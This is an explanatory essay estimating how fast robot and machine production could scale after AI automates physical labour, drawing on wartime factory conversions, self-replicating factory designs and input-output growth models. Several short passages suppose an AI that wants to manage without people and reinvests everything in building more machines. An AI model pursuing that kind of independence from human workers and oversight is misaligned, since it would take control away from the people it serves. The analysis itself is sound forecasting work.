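If the shock comes at the end of 2027, companies spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of production at full speed. Suppliers of precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, have to expand over the same period. Denain and Rivière therefore expect fewer humanoids than the 10 to 30 million that the wartime cases suggested. The table compares their judgements with the scenario's starting rate of 200,000 a year.

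| Humanoids per year at the end of 2030 | Judgement | Increase in three years | Implied doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | clearly achievable | 7.5 to 15 times | 9 to 12 months |
| 5–10 million | plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and factories open on schedule | 25 to 50 times | 6 to 8 months |
| Above 15 million | only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands | over 75 times | under 6 months |

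These are rates at the end of the year. If production grew steadily to a rate of 5 to 10 million a year, factories would build roughly 3 to 6 million humanoids during 2030, and at most 5 to 8 million would exist by the end of the year. Billions of people do physical work, so three years after robots learned to do it, there would be at most one humanoid for every few hundred of these workers.

The lowest row is very cautious for a world in which demand is unlimited. If production kept doubling every nine months, it would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030. Even forecasts that assume no shock are not much lower. IDC expects 750,000 humanoids to ship in 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million, up from 90,000 in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The range of 1.5 to 3 million is best understood as a floor, and 5 to 10 million as the estimate of production under a shock.

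Quadrupeds are simpler to build and already sell in larger numbers. Denain and Rivière regard 2 to 5 million a year as clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 8 to 15 million as a good central estimate. For drones, which small workshops can assemble, 100 to 200 million a year seems achievable, and 300 to 500 million seems ambitious but possible. A billion seems hard even with a great expansion in propeller production.

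Denain and Rivière also wrote a series of forecasting questions with Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions. In early December 2026, *Questions by exmateriae*, the page of the forecaster who posted several of the questions, showed an 80% chance that some organization or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. Bank of America expects the parts of a Chinese humanoid to cost less than $17,000 by 2030, so parts for 10 million would cost about $170 billion, or about a third of the project's budget. But the forecasters do not expect general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own until August 2032. That is a demanding test, but it suggests that a shock at the end of 2027 would be early.

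An older question comes closer to counting humanoids. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters predicted that 3.47 million would be sold for household tasks before 2031. Bank of America's path implies about 2.4 million sold for all purposes from 2026 to 2030, so this small group expected more sales than the bank, without assuming any shock. They were also very unsure. In an earlier round with 17 forecasters, the middle half of the predictions ran from 1.6 to 11.3 million.

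### What the estimate leaves out

Some companies are investing in production lines before the shock. Tesla's line alone is meant to build five times as many humanoids a year as Denain and Rivière assume for the whole world at the end of 2027. If robots became useful while such lines were half idle, production could jump within months, until reducers ran short. Such speculative investment makes the first year of their scenario look too slow.

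The value of robots could also raise the figures. As Denain and Rivière point out, machines that replace a large share of manual labour would be worth more than anything in their historical table, so companies would have stronger reasons to remove each obstacle. But wartime governments could order car makers to stop making cars, whereas robot makers without that power behind them would have to outbid other buyers for motors, sensors and building crews. It is unclear which effect is larger. The rubber plants at Institute suggest that a factory in the United States can be built in less than two years, and that a government which treated robots as an emergency could do it in a year or less.

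Other omissions make the estimate too high as a guide to how many robots would be at work. The forecast covers robots built, but a new humanoid still has to reach a workplace, learn the job and keep running. If humanoids wore out within a month, a problem Tesla is still working on, factories building 10 million a year would keep fewer than a million in service. The forecast also assumes the shock happens, so the expected number for 2030 must be lower than the forecast.

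Denain and Rivière deliberately make two large omissions, the largest in their analysis. They leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to shorten the timeline only after the first few waves of production, and they do not model what a superintelligent AI could do if it directed the expansion. Robots building robots would change the figures for 2030 much less than those for 2035. AI direction could matter from the first month because it needs no new machines. In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that human workers following an AI's instructions could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots replaced them. If they are right, an AI could expand production faster than human managers did in wartime, using the same workforce.

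## The view that car plants could be converted within a few years

While Denain and Rivière's forecast depends mainly on factories not yet built, car makers already run factories that turn steel, copper, motors, batteries and electronics into tens of millions of machines a year. If those factories switched to making robots, production could start near the scale of the car industry instead of taking decades to reach it.

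Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, made this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. The writer Benjamin Todd developed it into rough estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* in January 2025. He concluded that once robots can truly substitute for people in physical jobs, converted car factories could bring production to a billion humanoids a year within about five years, though it could also take much longer.

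The argument has four premises:

1. A humanoid robot consists of much the same things as a car.
2. The car industry already processes enough material for about a billion robots a year.
3. Robots that replaced workers would earn enough to pay for the conversion.
4. Car makers switched to aircraft and tanks within a few years in the Second World War, so they could switch again.

### Robots per car

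The claim about material comes from a short calculation. Todd takes world production as 90 million cars a year, at 1,500 kg each, and a robot's mass as 80 kg:

90 million × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg / 80 kg ≈ 1.7 billion robots a year

Todd then assumes that conversion would waste half of this capacity, leaving about 840 million robots a year, or roughly a billion. Shulman reached the same figure by starting from a lower count, just over 60 million cars, and assuming no waste. If car makers converted only half of their plants, Todd's method would still give about 420 million robots a year, more than 40 times the 10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030.

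By Todd's figures, a converted plant would build about nine robots in place of each car. Denain and Rivière, however, assume that robot factories can build nearly as many humanoids per square foot as car factories build cars, which implies only about one robot per car, or about 80 million robots a year if all the world's car plants were converted. Tesla's million-a-year robot line, which replaces two car models, will be a better test. If it reaches that rate, nine robots per car will look realistic, at least for final assembly.

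### What the robots would cost

Todd's argument that conversion would pay relies on a *learning curve*, the fall in unit cost that accompanies each doubling of cumulative production. If cost falls by a fraction *r* with each doubling, then after *n* doublings

unit cost = starting cost × (1 − *r*)^*n*

Todd starts from a cost of $100,000 per humanoid and assumes it falls 20% each time production doubles, the rate for solar power. After ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, a humanoid would cost $100,000 × 0.8^10, or about $11,000, which is close to the cost of making a car. Todd uses annual instead of cumulative production, but the two grow at the same rate when growth is steady.

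The result depends heavily on *r*. Todd cites rates from 5% to 40% in other industries, and over ten doublings these would give anything from $60,000 to $600. There is some evidence that 20% is about right for robots. *The industrial explosion* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs have recently been falling by 40% a year. If that applies to humanoids, whose production has been doubling about every six months, their costs are falling by 22% per doubling. But part of the fall may reflect a shift towards smaller, simpler models.

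Todd thinks the cost of a humanoid could eventually fall to $2,000. A humanoid needs about a tenth as much material as a car, which suggests $1,000, and Todd doubles this in case the parts for fine movement remain hard to make. The learning curve gives a similar estimate of about $2,500, because going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes almost 17 doublings.

The table converts these prices into an hourly cost, using Todd's assumption that a robot works around the clock for three years.

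| Cost per hour of work | $10,000 robot | $2,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Maintenance, at a third of the purchase price per year | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Electricity, 0.3 kW at $0.10 per kWh | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Total | about $0.80 | under $0.20 |

Running the AI would add perhaps $10 an hour at first, based on the price of OpenAI's most expensive model when Todd was writing. Todd expects algorithms to become three times as efficient each year, which would cut the cost to between one and two cents an hour after six years.

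The three-year working life is the most doubtful of these assumptions. If a $10,000 robot wore out in a month, which Tesla is trying to prevent, the hardware alone would cost about $14 an hour. That would still undercut many workers in rich countries, but few in poor ones.

If robots did last, the profits could easily pay for conversion. Shulman supposes that a robot working day and night as well as a top factory worker would produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year. At a price of $50,000, it would pay for itself within months. Car makers would give up a lot of revenue by converting, since they take in over $2 trillion a year, against tens of billions for makers of industrial robots. But early buyers would pay far more than $2,000 for such a robot, and conversion would stay profitable until robots became plentiful.

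### What happened when car makers converted

When William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, turned to the car industry for weapons, he thought it would take 18 months to put the machine tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output, according to the USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*.

General Motors' own conversion produced its first aircraft much sooner than that. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy wanted more Wildcat fighters and Avenger torpedo bombers than their designer, Grumman, had room to build, and General Motors had idle car plants in New York, New Jersey and Maryland. The company formed a new division, Eastern Aircraft, on 21 January 1942, but had no suitable factory for the two planes. *From Building Buicks to Bombers During WWII* describes the one candidate, an assembly plant at Linden, New Jersey, as obviously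 too small, so the company had to organize engineering, manufacturing and assembly almost from scratch.

The division drew on five car factories. According to History of War's *Eastern TBM-1 Avenger*, three made parts and sub-assemblies, Linden assembled the fighters, and a plant at Trenton assembled the bombers. When the division's managers and engineers visited Grumman, they found what General Aviation News (2020) calls a "vast gulf" between its methods and their own. The materials and the reasoning behind the engineering were both different.

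General Motors' Eastern Aircraft Division flew its first Wildcat on 31 August 1942, seven months after the division was formed and less than five months after it received the contract. Inspectors had taken that plane apart and refitted it more than once, so it was hardly mass-produced. The division's plants built over 800 of this first version in 1943, according to History of War's *Eastern Aircraft Division FM-1 Wildcat*.

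Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, is the best-known case, but it was a new factory, not a converted one. It was under construction in 1941 and began making parts in the summer of 1942. Ford had promised a B-24 bomber every hour. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* attributes much of the delay to the government's repeated design changes. Ford's methods required a fixed design, so every change meant slow and costly work on the assembly line, and by 1943 critics were calling the plant "Will it Run". It reached the promised rate only in April 1944, when it built 453 bombers in 468 working hours. That was almost two years after production began and about three after construction began, much as Knudsen had expected. Later that year the government cut its orders because it wanted a newer bomber, the B-29, which other plants would build.

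Government agencies also rationed raw materials, and car makers ran into shortages in 1942 and 1943, according to EBSCO. But General Motors estimated that two-thirds of its war work was on products it had never made before, so inexperience with a product did not stop it.

The wartime record therefore supports Todd on timing, since producing a first robot within one year and reaching full output within three would fit within five years. It is much weaker evidence about quantity. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years requires output to grow tenfold every year. Even starting from the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière assume, output would have to grow 5.5-fold every year, which is faster than in any of their six historical cases. Todd would answer that growth rates for new industries don't apply if existing plants can switch over. Without conversion, Todd expects much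 slower growth. Going from 10,000 to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year, and 44 years if it grew by 30% a year, Todd's lower bound.

### With a superintelligence in charge

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Todd with two guesses. If people ran the expansion with wartime urgency, production might rise tenfold a year and reach a billion robots in five years. If a superintelligence directed the expansion and governments waived the usual rules, production would reach a billion a year within about a year of the superintelligence's arrival. He imagined it spending a week planning how to refit existing factories and six months carrying out the plan, which would bring production to a million robots a year.

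The guess for a human-run expansion looks too fast given Kokotajlo's own reading of the war. In that reading, production of combat aircraft rose tenfold within one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. If robot production followed the same pattern, it would take about 15 years to grow from 10,000 to a billion.

This also matters for Kokotajlo's guess, which is based on wartime speeds. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo said that a superintelligence might transform an economy about five times as fast as people did in the war. Kokotajlo argued that the best industrialists, such as Elon Musk, already work several times faster than their rivals, so human managers are probably far from the limit on speed. A fivefold speed-up would shorten a five-year expansion to one year and a 15-year expansion to three.

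In Shulman's account, the extra speed would come from AI directing human workers. Factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do, and an AI could take over that part of the job. It could watch through a phone mounted on a headset and tell an untrained worker which part to fit next. Billions of people could then do skilled manual work before there were many robots. Shulman suggests that this workforce could expand the converted industry to ten times the size of today's car industry, making 10 billion humanoids a year.

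*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is similar but has far fewer robots. In it, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the work and directs human builders through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots of many kinds each month, or 12 million a year. That is about one-eightieth of the billion in Kokotajlo's reply to Todd, and only a little above Denain and Rivière's range for humanoids two years later.

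In the *AI 2027* scenario, the robot economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it can trade. According to a footnote, trade helps most at the start, when the human economy has plenty of equipment to buy or strip for parts. Later, the robot economy needs more than people can sell it.

The group has since moved back the date when it expects the build-up to start, but has changed its view much less on how fast the build-up could go. By the time of a 2026 interview, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2029. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 by default. It recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, under a plan that includes negotiated limits on robot production. Yet *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*,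 a summary of the interview, reports that even under this plan the economy would roughly double every year.

### Equal mass, different machining

The weakest premise is that robots and cars are made of similar parts. Most of a car's mass is in its body, frame, wheels and other large parts. A car plant stamps sheet metal into panels, welds and paints them, and fits components that suppliers deliver. A humanoid has little bodywork and dozens of joints. Most of these joints need a motor, bearings, sensors and a precision gearbox or screw, and the presses that stamp car panels can't cut the teeth of small gears.

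Todd allows only a factor of two for waste. If each kilogram of robot took ten times as much machining as a kilogram of car, the same machine hours would yield about 170 million robots a year. That would still be an enormous number, but it could be reached only if the machines could do the work, and much of the car industry's equipment would be the wrong kind.

A reader commenting on Todd's post added that a large car plant depends on rings of suppliers around it, and that the flow of parts, rather than the factory, usually limits production. The reader also expected scaling up robots to take 20 years because people still build such precise machinery by hand. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, given production lines such as UBTECH's. The point about suppliers is better supported. Denain and Rivière estimate that the supply of precision reducers would cap production at about 500,000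 humanoids a year, a two-thousandth of Todd's billion, and converting assembly halls would not raise that cap.

Defenders of conversion reply that cars and robots are more alike than they look. Electric cars contain batteries, chips, motors and sensors, and Tesla makes both cars and humanoids. The car industry also includes transmission plants, which cut gears in huge numbers, though not to the precision that a robot's reducers need. Early robots could also be crude, since a factory robot that stayed plugged into the wall, worked at half speed and wore out in a year could still be worth building.

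Kokotajlo's more general answer is that wartime industry faced bottlenecks too, so the historical pace already includes the time people needed to overcome them. This is a good reply to the objection that a shortage of machine tools would stop the conversion, because Knudsen faced the same shortage. It is less convincing for a parts industry that has to grow 2,000-fold. Even wartime synthetic rubber production grew only 180-fold in two years, and it was replacing a material the country already used on that scale.

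Conversion looks more plausible if the robots don't have to be humanoids. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to want self-driving vehicles, mining and construction robots, and machine tools as well as humanoids, and car plants are much better suited to building vehicles than robot hands. An AI could therefore gain millions of wheeled robot bodies while still lacking machines for delicate work. Shulman regards hands as the scarcest part of a robot, so human workers would have to provide most of the hands at first.

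## The view that robots building robots would double each year

Once the world has converted its car plants to make robots, increasing production further would require new factories, along with the mines, steelworks and power stations that supply them. In *The industrial explosion* (May 2025), Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought estimate that if machines did all of this building, the world's robots and other machinery could double about once a year, even with today's physical technology.

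Proponents of this view argue that the stock of machinery grows slowly now because only a small part of it makes more machinery and because people have to operate it. A company that builds a second factory has to hire a second workforce, which no factory can produce. If robots did the operators' work, factories could make their own workers, and every new factory would help build the next ones faster.

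Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to follow one in which AI directs human workers. They call it an explosion because they expect the doubling time to start at one year and shorten as robots become easier to build. In the online discussion of *The industrial explosion*, one of them said the analysis assumes AI that thinks as well as top humans, but no better.

### What has to copy itself

Davidson and Hadshar imagine a network of factories in which machines make parts for other machines, until the network as a whole can produce everything in it. They do not expect any single robot to build a copy of itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoids, because people designed today's equipment for human workers. Later machines could take whatever shape suited the job.

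The idea of machines that build copies of themselves dates back at least to the late 1940s, well before modern robotics, when the mathematician John von Neumann described such a machine in lectures. One part, the constructor, could build any machine from a coded description. A second part copied descriptions, and a third controlled the other two. Given a description of the whole machine, the constructor would build a new one and the copier would supply it with the same description, so the new machine could reproduce too. Von Neumann let his machine collect ready-made parts from its surroundings, whereas a robot economy would have to make them.

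A NASA study group took up that problem in the summer of 1980 by designing a factory that would grow on the Moon. Rockets would deliver a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Its robots would dig up lunar soil, extract metals and other materials, make parts and assemble them under a canopy of solar cells, producing a second factory in about a year. The group used the term *closure* for the share of its own parts, tools and materials that such a system makes. Full closure requires the factory to make every kind of part, in sufficient numbers, and fast enough to keep up with the rest of the system. The group thought some parts, such as computer chips, might have to come from Earth, and compared these to vitamins, which a body needs in small amounts but cannot make.

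Even a small gap in closure leads to a large demand for imports when the system grows exponentially. A 100-tonne factory with 95% closure needs 5 tonnes of imports for each copy. After ten doublings there would be 1,024 factories, and the next doubling would need 5,120 tonnes of imports. The supply of imports has to double every year too, or it will limit the system's growth.

Closure measured by weight can also mislead, because a robot doesn't work without chips, however little they weigh, and chip factories are among the hardest to copy. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* who recommended the NASA study thought its light treatment of electronics could be overlooked, since electronics make up so little of the mass. That is reasonable in an estimate of how much energy the factory needs, but not of whether it can make working robots. On Earth a robot economy could start growing with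 low closure, because it could buy chips from people for years. An AI that wanted to manage without people would need nearly full closure.

### How quickly machinery makes machinery

For their preferred estimate, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value of factories' equipment and buildings with what the factories produce in a year. US manufacturers held about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and used it to produce about $2.6 trillion of value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. If all of that value took the form of new capital, replacing the original stock would take

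$5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar print both amounts in billions, which must be a mistake. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder's study of the same question, puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion. Davidson and Hadshar's summary table also inverts the ratio, giving value added divided by capital, but they apply it correctly in the text.

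The figure of 2.1 years is a simple payback time, calculated as if the new machines stood idle until there were as many of them as old ones. If each machine helped to build the rest as soon as it was finished, the stock would double sooner. Each dollar of capital produces about 48 cents a year, so with continuous reinvestment the stock would grow at a rate of 0.48 a year and double in 0.693 / 0.48, or about 1.4 years.

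Wear and construction time cancel out this gain. Binder gives depreciation rates of 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for structures, so suppose that 8% of the whole stock wears out each year. Suppose also that new capital takes a year to start producing. The growth rate *g* then solves

*g* = 0.48 × e^(−*g*) − 0.08

where the exponential term reflects the fact that machines starting work today came from last year's smaller economy.

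| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Simple payback | – | 2.1 years |
| Continuous reinvestment | 0.48 | 1.4 years |
| With 8% wear a year | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| With a one-year lag, no wear | 0.34 | 2.0 years |
| With both | 0.28 | 2.5 years |

Two years is therefore a fair starting point, although simple payback is the wrong formula for calculating it. Davidson and Hadshar reduce this to one year through several adjustments. They accept that complex factories often take more than a year to build, but think this matters little because builders in a hurry have finished very ambitious ones in less. They also accept that the calculation leaves out the cost of labour, roughly half the cost of producing capital, but expect robots to be cheaper than people and automated factories to gain more by running day and night.

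The cost of replacing the workers looks manageable. US manufacturers employ about 13 million people. Replacing each of them with a $100,000 robot would add $1.3 trillion to the capital stock and lengthen the simple payback time to 2.6 years. If a third as many robots each worked three shifts, the payback time would be 2.2 years.

Better management brings the estimate down to a year. Davidson and Hadshar think that abundant AI labour could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year. They estimated that AI could make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, then reduced the combined factor of six because new factories are hard to build quickly. The threefold gain comes from studies of how far the best firms outperform the average. But good firms may also have better equipment, which an AI could not supply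 through better instructions alone. Another commenter on *The industrial explosion* pointed out that metal and chemical plants typically run around the clock already. A self-building economy would depend heavily on those industries, and they have the least to gain from longer hours.

### How quickly a robot repays its cost

The other estimate in *The industrial explosion* starts with a single humanoid. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots able to do any physical job appear tomorrow, with unlimited AI to direct them. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, they assume, get twice as much done in each, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. A robot that cost $100,000 would therefore pay for itself in five months. They put the cost of current humanoids at $30,000 to $150,000, which would give payback times from six weeks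 to seven and a half months.

But the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because accountants spread that cost over, say, ten years of output. If the number of robots has to double in one year, the factories must double that year too, and their cost must be spread over one year's output. The factory cost per robot is then ten times as high. In general, it is multiplied by ten divided by the doubling time in years.

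Davidson and Hadshar work out the effect only roughly, but it can be put in a formula. Let *s* be the share of a robot's price that pays for factories and equipment, and *T* the doubling time in years. The robots' earnings cover the full cost when

$240,000 × *T* = $100,000 × (1 − *s* + 10*s*/*T*)

| Share of the price that pays for factories | Doubling time | Doubling time if all costs halve |
|---|---|---|
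| 20% | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 100% | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |

The middle column matches Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to two years. They add that rushing also costs money, since doubling in five months would require building new factories within weeks.

They then reduce the estimate to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers, managers and others whose mental work adds to the price of a robot. They say the doubling time would halve if that work accounts for half the cost. In the last column of the table, however, halving every cost shortens the doubling time by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5, because faster growth leaves less time to pay for each factory. A doubling time of about one year is still reasonable, but a much shorter one would require most of the cost to lie outside the factories.

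A robot must also last long enough to repay its cost. A $100,000 robot that wore out in a month would earn only $20,000. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight than the one based on factories.

### Dollars and machines

Both estimates measure value in dollars, but a self-building economy needs specific goods, such as machine tools. US manufacturers' $2.6 trillion of value added also includes food, medicine and clothing, and a bakery cannot switch to making lathes. The estimate therefore assumes that manufacturers could move into capital goods and still produce as much value from each dollar of equipment.

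The estimate also leaves out most of the supply chain upstream of manufacturing. Value added excludes the electricity and ore that manufacturers buy, and the $5.4 trillion excludes the power stations and mines that supply them. In reply to a critic of *The industrial explosion*, one of its authors said that the method accounts for resources because physical capital can produce value by mining as well as by manufacturing. That would be true if the ratio covered the whole supply chain, but Davidson and Hadshar took it from manufacturing alone. If mines and power stations need more capital per dollar of value added than manufacturers do, the full system will double more slowly than the estimate implies.

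Prices would also change, which matters most for the estimate based on a single robot. A robot's work is worth $240,000 a year only while human labour sets the price. Once hundreds of millions of robots were competing for the same jobs, each would earn much less, even if it laid just as many bricks. The cost of making a robot would fall too, but not necessarily at the same rate. The five-month payback shows that there would be strong demand for the first robots, but it is little guide to how long the millionth robot would take to produce its share of the next factory.

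In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) gives the example of a $30,000 robot that would repay its price in six weeks by replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock. Binder still expects an automated economy to take about a year to double, because robots would be only a small part of what it had to build.

### The tasks that machines cannot do

The yearly doubling also assumes that machines can do every task that growth requires. If robots could do everything except repair a certain kind of furnace, the number of people who could repair furnaces would eventually limit the number of furnaces. Economists call such tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that about 2% of the tasks still done by people have been automated each year. At that rate, half of the remaining tasks would still need people after 34 years.

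Binder replies that a few missing tasks would matter less than they seem to, because workers freed from the automated tasks could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. With yearly doubling, that would take a little over four years, during which AI would probably learn the remaining tasks. This answer is strong if most people can learn the missing tasks, but weaker if the tasks require rare skills, since millions of former drivers could not quickly become specialists in chip-making equipment.

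The economist's model produces slow growth mainly because unautomated tasks hold back everything else. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that this effect stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether general-purpose robots will arrive and how completely they will replace people. Even if only one task in 20 still needed people, an AI trying to do without them would be seriously dependent on them, because those workers could stop the expansion by refusing to work.

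### Reinvestment, mines and raw materials

In the online discussion of *The industrial explosion*, one of its authors made an important correction, noting that the estimates assume the economy reinvests everything it makes, whereas people now consume about 80% of output and reinvest 20%. At that rate, the author said, doubling would take five times as long.

Wear makes the effect larger still. Suppose that AI doubles the yearly output of each dollar of capital from 48 to 96 cents. Reinvesting a fifth of that output would add 19% to the capital stock each year. After losing 8% to wear, the stock would grow about 11% a year and take over six years to double. Without the gain from AI, doubling would take more than 40 years. But owners would have good reason to reinvest more if machines paid for themselves so quickly. Binder estimates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would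 double every 20 months. An AI that controlled the machines and aimed only to build more of them could reinvest nearly everything.

A critic in the same discussion objected that mines cannot keep up with yearly doubling. Developers typically need more than a decade to explore a site and establish that a mine is feasible, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. The author answered that a three-year construction time doesn't impose a three-year doubling time. Builders could start eight times as much mining capacity at once and have it ready when the economy had grown eightfold. Mines cost much less than factories, so this would be affordable. This doesn't resolve the delay of a decade or more before construction, unless the expansion can use deposits already surveyed or AI can survey new ones much faster.

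Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials would run short, because shortages have never capped economic growth. People have found substitutes, used less or improved their mines. Another commenter thought this record covered too little growth to settle the matter. The world economy has gone through four or five tenfold increases in the past 10,000 years. On that evidence, a shortage during the next tenfold increase would be surprising, but one within the next thousandfold increase would not be particularly surprising. An economy that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in a decade.

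### One year or a few

Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They estimate an initial doubling time of about a year in the main text, but conclude the appendix with "a few years, rather than months or decades", after noting that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

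The doubling time greatly affects the number of robots. If 8 million humanoids existed at the end of 2030, the most that Denain and Rivière's central forecast would allow, seven doublings would bring the total to about a billion. That would happen at the end of 2037 with yearly doubling, and at the end of 2051 with a doubling every three years.

Davidson and Hadshar point out that the number of robots could grow faster than this at first, because people would help build them and manufacturers could convert existing factories before they had to build new ones.

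## Testing yearly doubling against national production accounts

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate in *The industrial explosion* leaves out most of the mines, power stations and builders that manufacturers depend on. In 2026, Binder, a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, included them by using the US government's records of what each industry buys from every other. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he calculates that an economy run entirely by machines could double in about a year with present-day methods if it reinvested everything it made. This is the most detailed support for yearly doubling, but it assumes an economy that already has the right industries in the right proportions. Binder estimates that today's economy would need several years to reach that point.

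### Input-output tables and the maximum growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. Each column of an input-output table lists the inputs to one product, such as the dollar amounts of electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945, as Binder recounts, Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

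The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the responses into tables. Producing the tables takes so long that the newest detailed set covers 2017. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. Binder combines these sources for 398 industries. He adds the public roads, water systems and power companies that private industry relies on, which raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

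If the economy does not trade with the outside world, everything it makes has one of four uses:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn capital + new capital + consumption

In symbols, this is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *B*(d*x*/d*t*) + *c*

where *x* lists the yearly output of each industry and *c* lists what people consume. *A*, *D* and *B* are matrices, or grids of numbers. For each unit of an industry's yearly output, *A* gives the goods it uses up, *D* the capital it wears out and *B* the capital it must hold. Since d*x*/d*t* is the rate at which output is rising, *B*(d*x*/d*t*) is the new capital that the rise requires. The textbook version in Watkins's *Dynamic Input-Output Analysis* is the same apart from the term for wear.

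John von Neumann, who also described the self-copying machine, worked out how fast such a system can grow. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) states the problem as finding the largest factor by which the output of every good can exceed the amount of that good that went in. If even the largest factor is below one, the system shrinks. To find the growth rate from Leontief's tables, set consumption to zero and let every industry grow at the same rate *g*. The balance becomes

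(*I* − *A* − *D*)*v* = *gBv*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged, and *v* gives the relative sizes of the industries. Mathematicians call this an eigenvalue problem, because only certain values of *g* solve it. The one that matters comes with a *v* in which every industry has a positive size. That *g* is the maximum growth rate, and *v* is the mix of industries that achieves it. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that such a solution exists for an ordinary economy, and QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, an online lecture with computer code, uses the theorem to solve von Neumann's model.

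The maximum growth rate is finite even if labour costs nothing, because making each new machine and its materials takes up time on existing machines. Vienneau (2014), in *Even If Workers Could Live On Air*, notes that the inputs that production requires are enough to limit growth in an economy where wages are zero and robots produce robots.

### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel, and ore is free. Producing one machine a year requires 1.0 machine at work and uses up 0.4 units of steel. Producing one unit of steel a year requires 1.5 machines at work.

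If the economy makes 100 machines a year, it needs 100 machines to build them and 40 units of steel. Making the steel occupies another 60 machines, so the economy has 160 machines altogether. When every new machine goes straight to work, the growth rate is

*g* = 100 / 160 = 1 / 1.6 = 0.625 a year

and the economy doubles in 0.693 / 0.625, or 1.1 years. The matrix equation gives the same answer. With *m* for machine output and *s* for steel output, its two rows are

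steel: *s* = 0.4*m*

machines: *m* = *g*(1.0*m* + 1.5*s*) = 1.6*gm*

so *g* must be 1/1.6 whatever the size of the economy.

If 5% of the machines wear out each year, the economy loses 8 of its 160 machines, so only 92 of the 100 new ones add to the stock. Growth falls to 92/160, or 0.575 a year, and the doubling time rises to 1.2 years.

A calculation that counted only the machine builders, and ignored steel, would give a growth rate of 1.0 a year and a doubling time of about eight months. Estimates based on manufacturing alone can be wrong in the same way. To grow at the maximum rate, the economy in this example must keep five-eighths of its machines building machines and three-eighths making steel. If it has too many of either, some of them will stand idle.

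### Results for the United States

The growth rate depends on how heavily plants are used, so Binder calculates it for several levels of use. "Full production" means plants run at full capacity during their existing shifts. "Emergency" means they run day and night, as in wartime, with stops for maintenance. The last level is a theoretical maximum, with every plant running every hour of the week. He expects an automated economy to fall between the last two.

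He also varies the cost of replacing workers. In the central case, a $30,000 robot runs around the clock and does the work of about four people. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre, where $425,000 of equipment and buildings provides enough computing to match the thinking of about 130 workers. The data centre figure is very uncertain because it depends on how much computing is needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of 10,000. The pessimistic case therefore assumes that both robots and computing cost ten times as much.

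| Plant use | Free labour | $30,000 robots | Tenfold costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 a year (doubles in 1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production | 0.77 (0.9 years) | 0.72 (1.0 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (0.5 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

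These are growth rates for the whole automated economy, with all output reinvested. Binder gets a doubling time of about a year without assuming, as Davidson and Hadshar do, that AI would manage factories better than people do. The economy he models grows faster because it stops making consumer goods and concentrates on the industries needed for growth.

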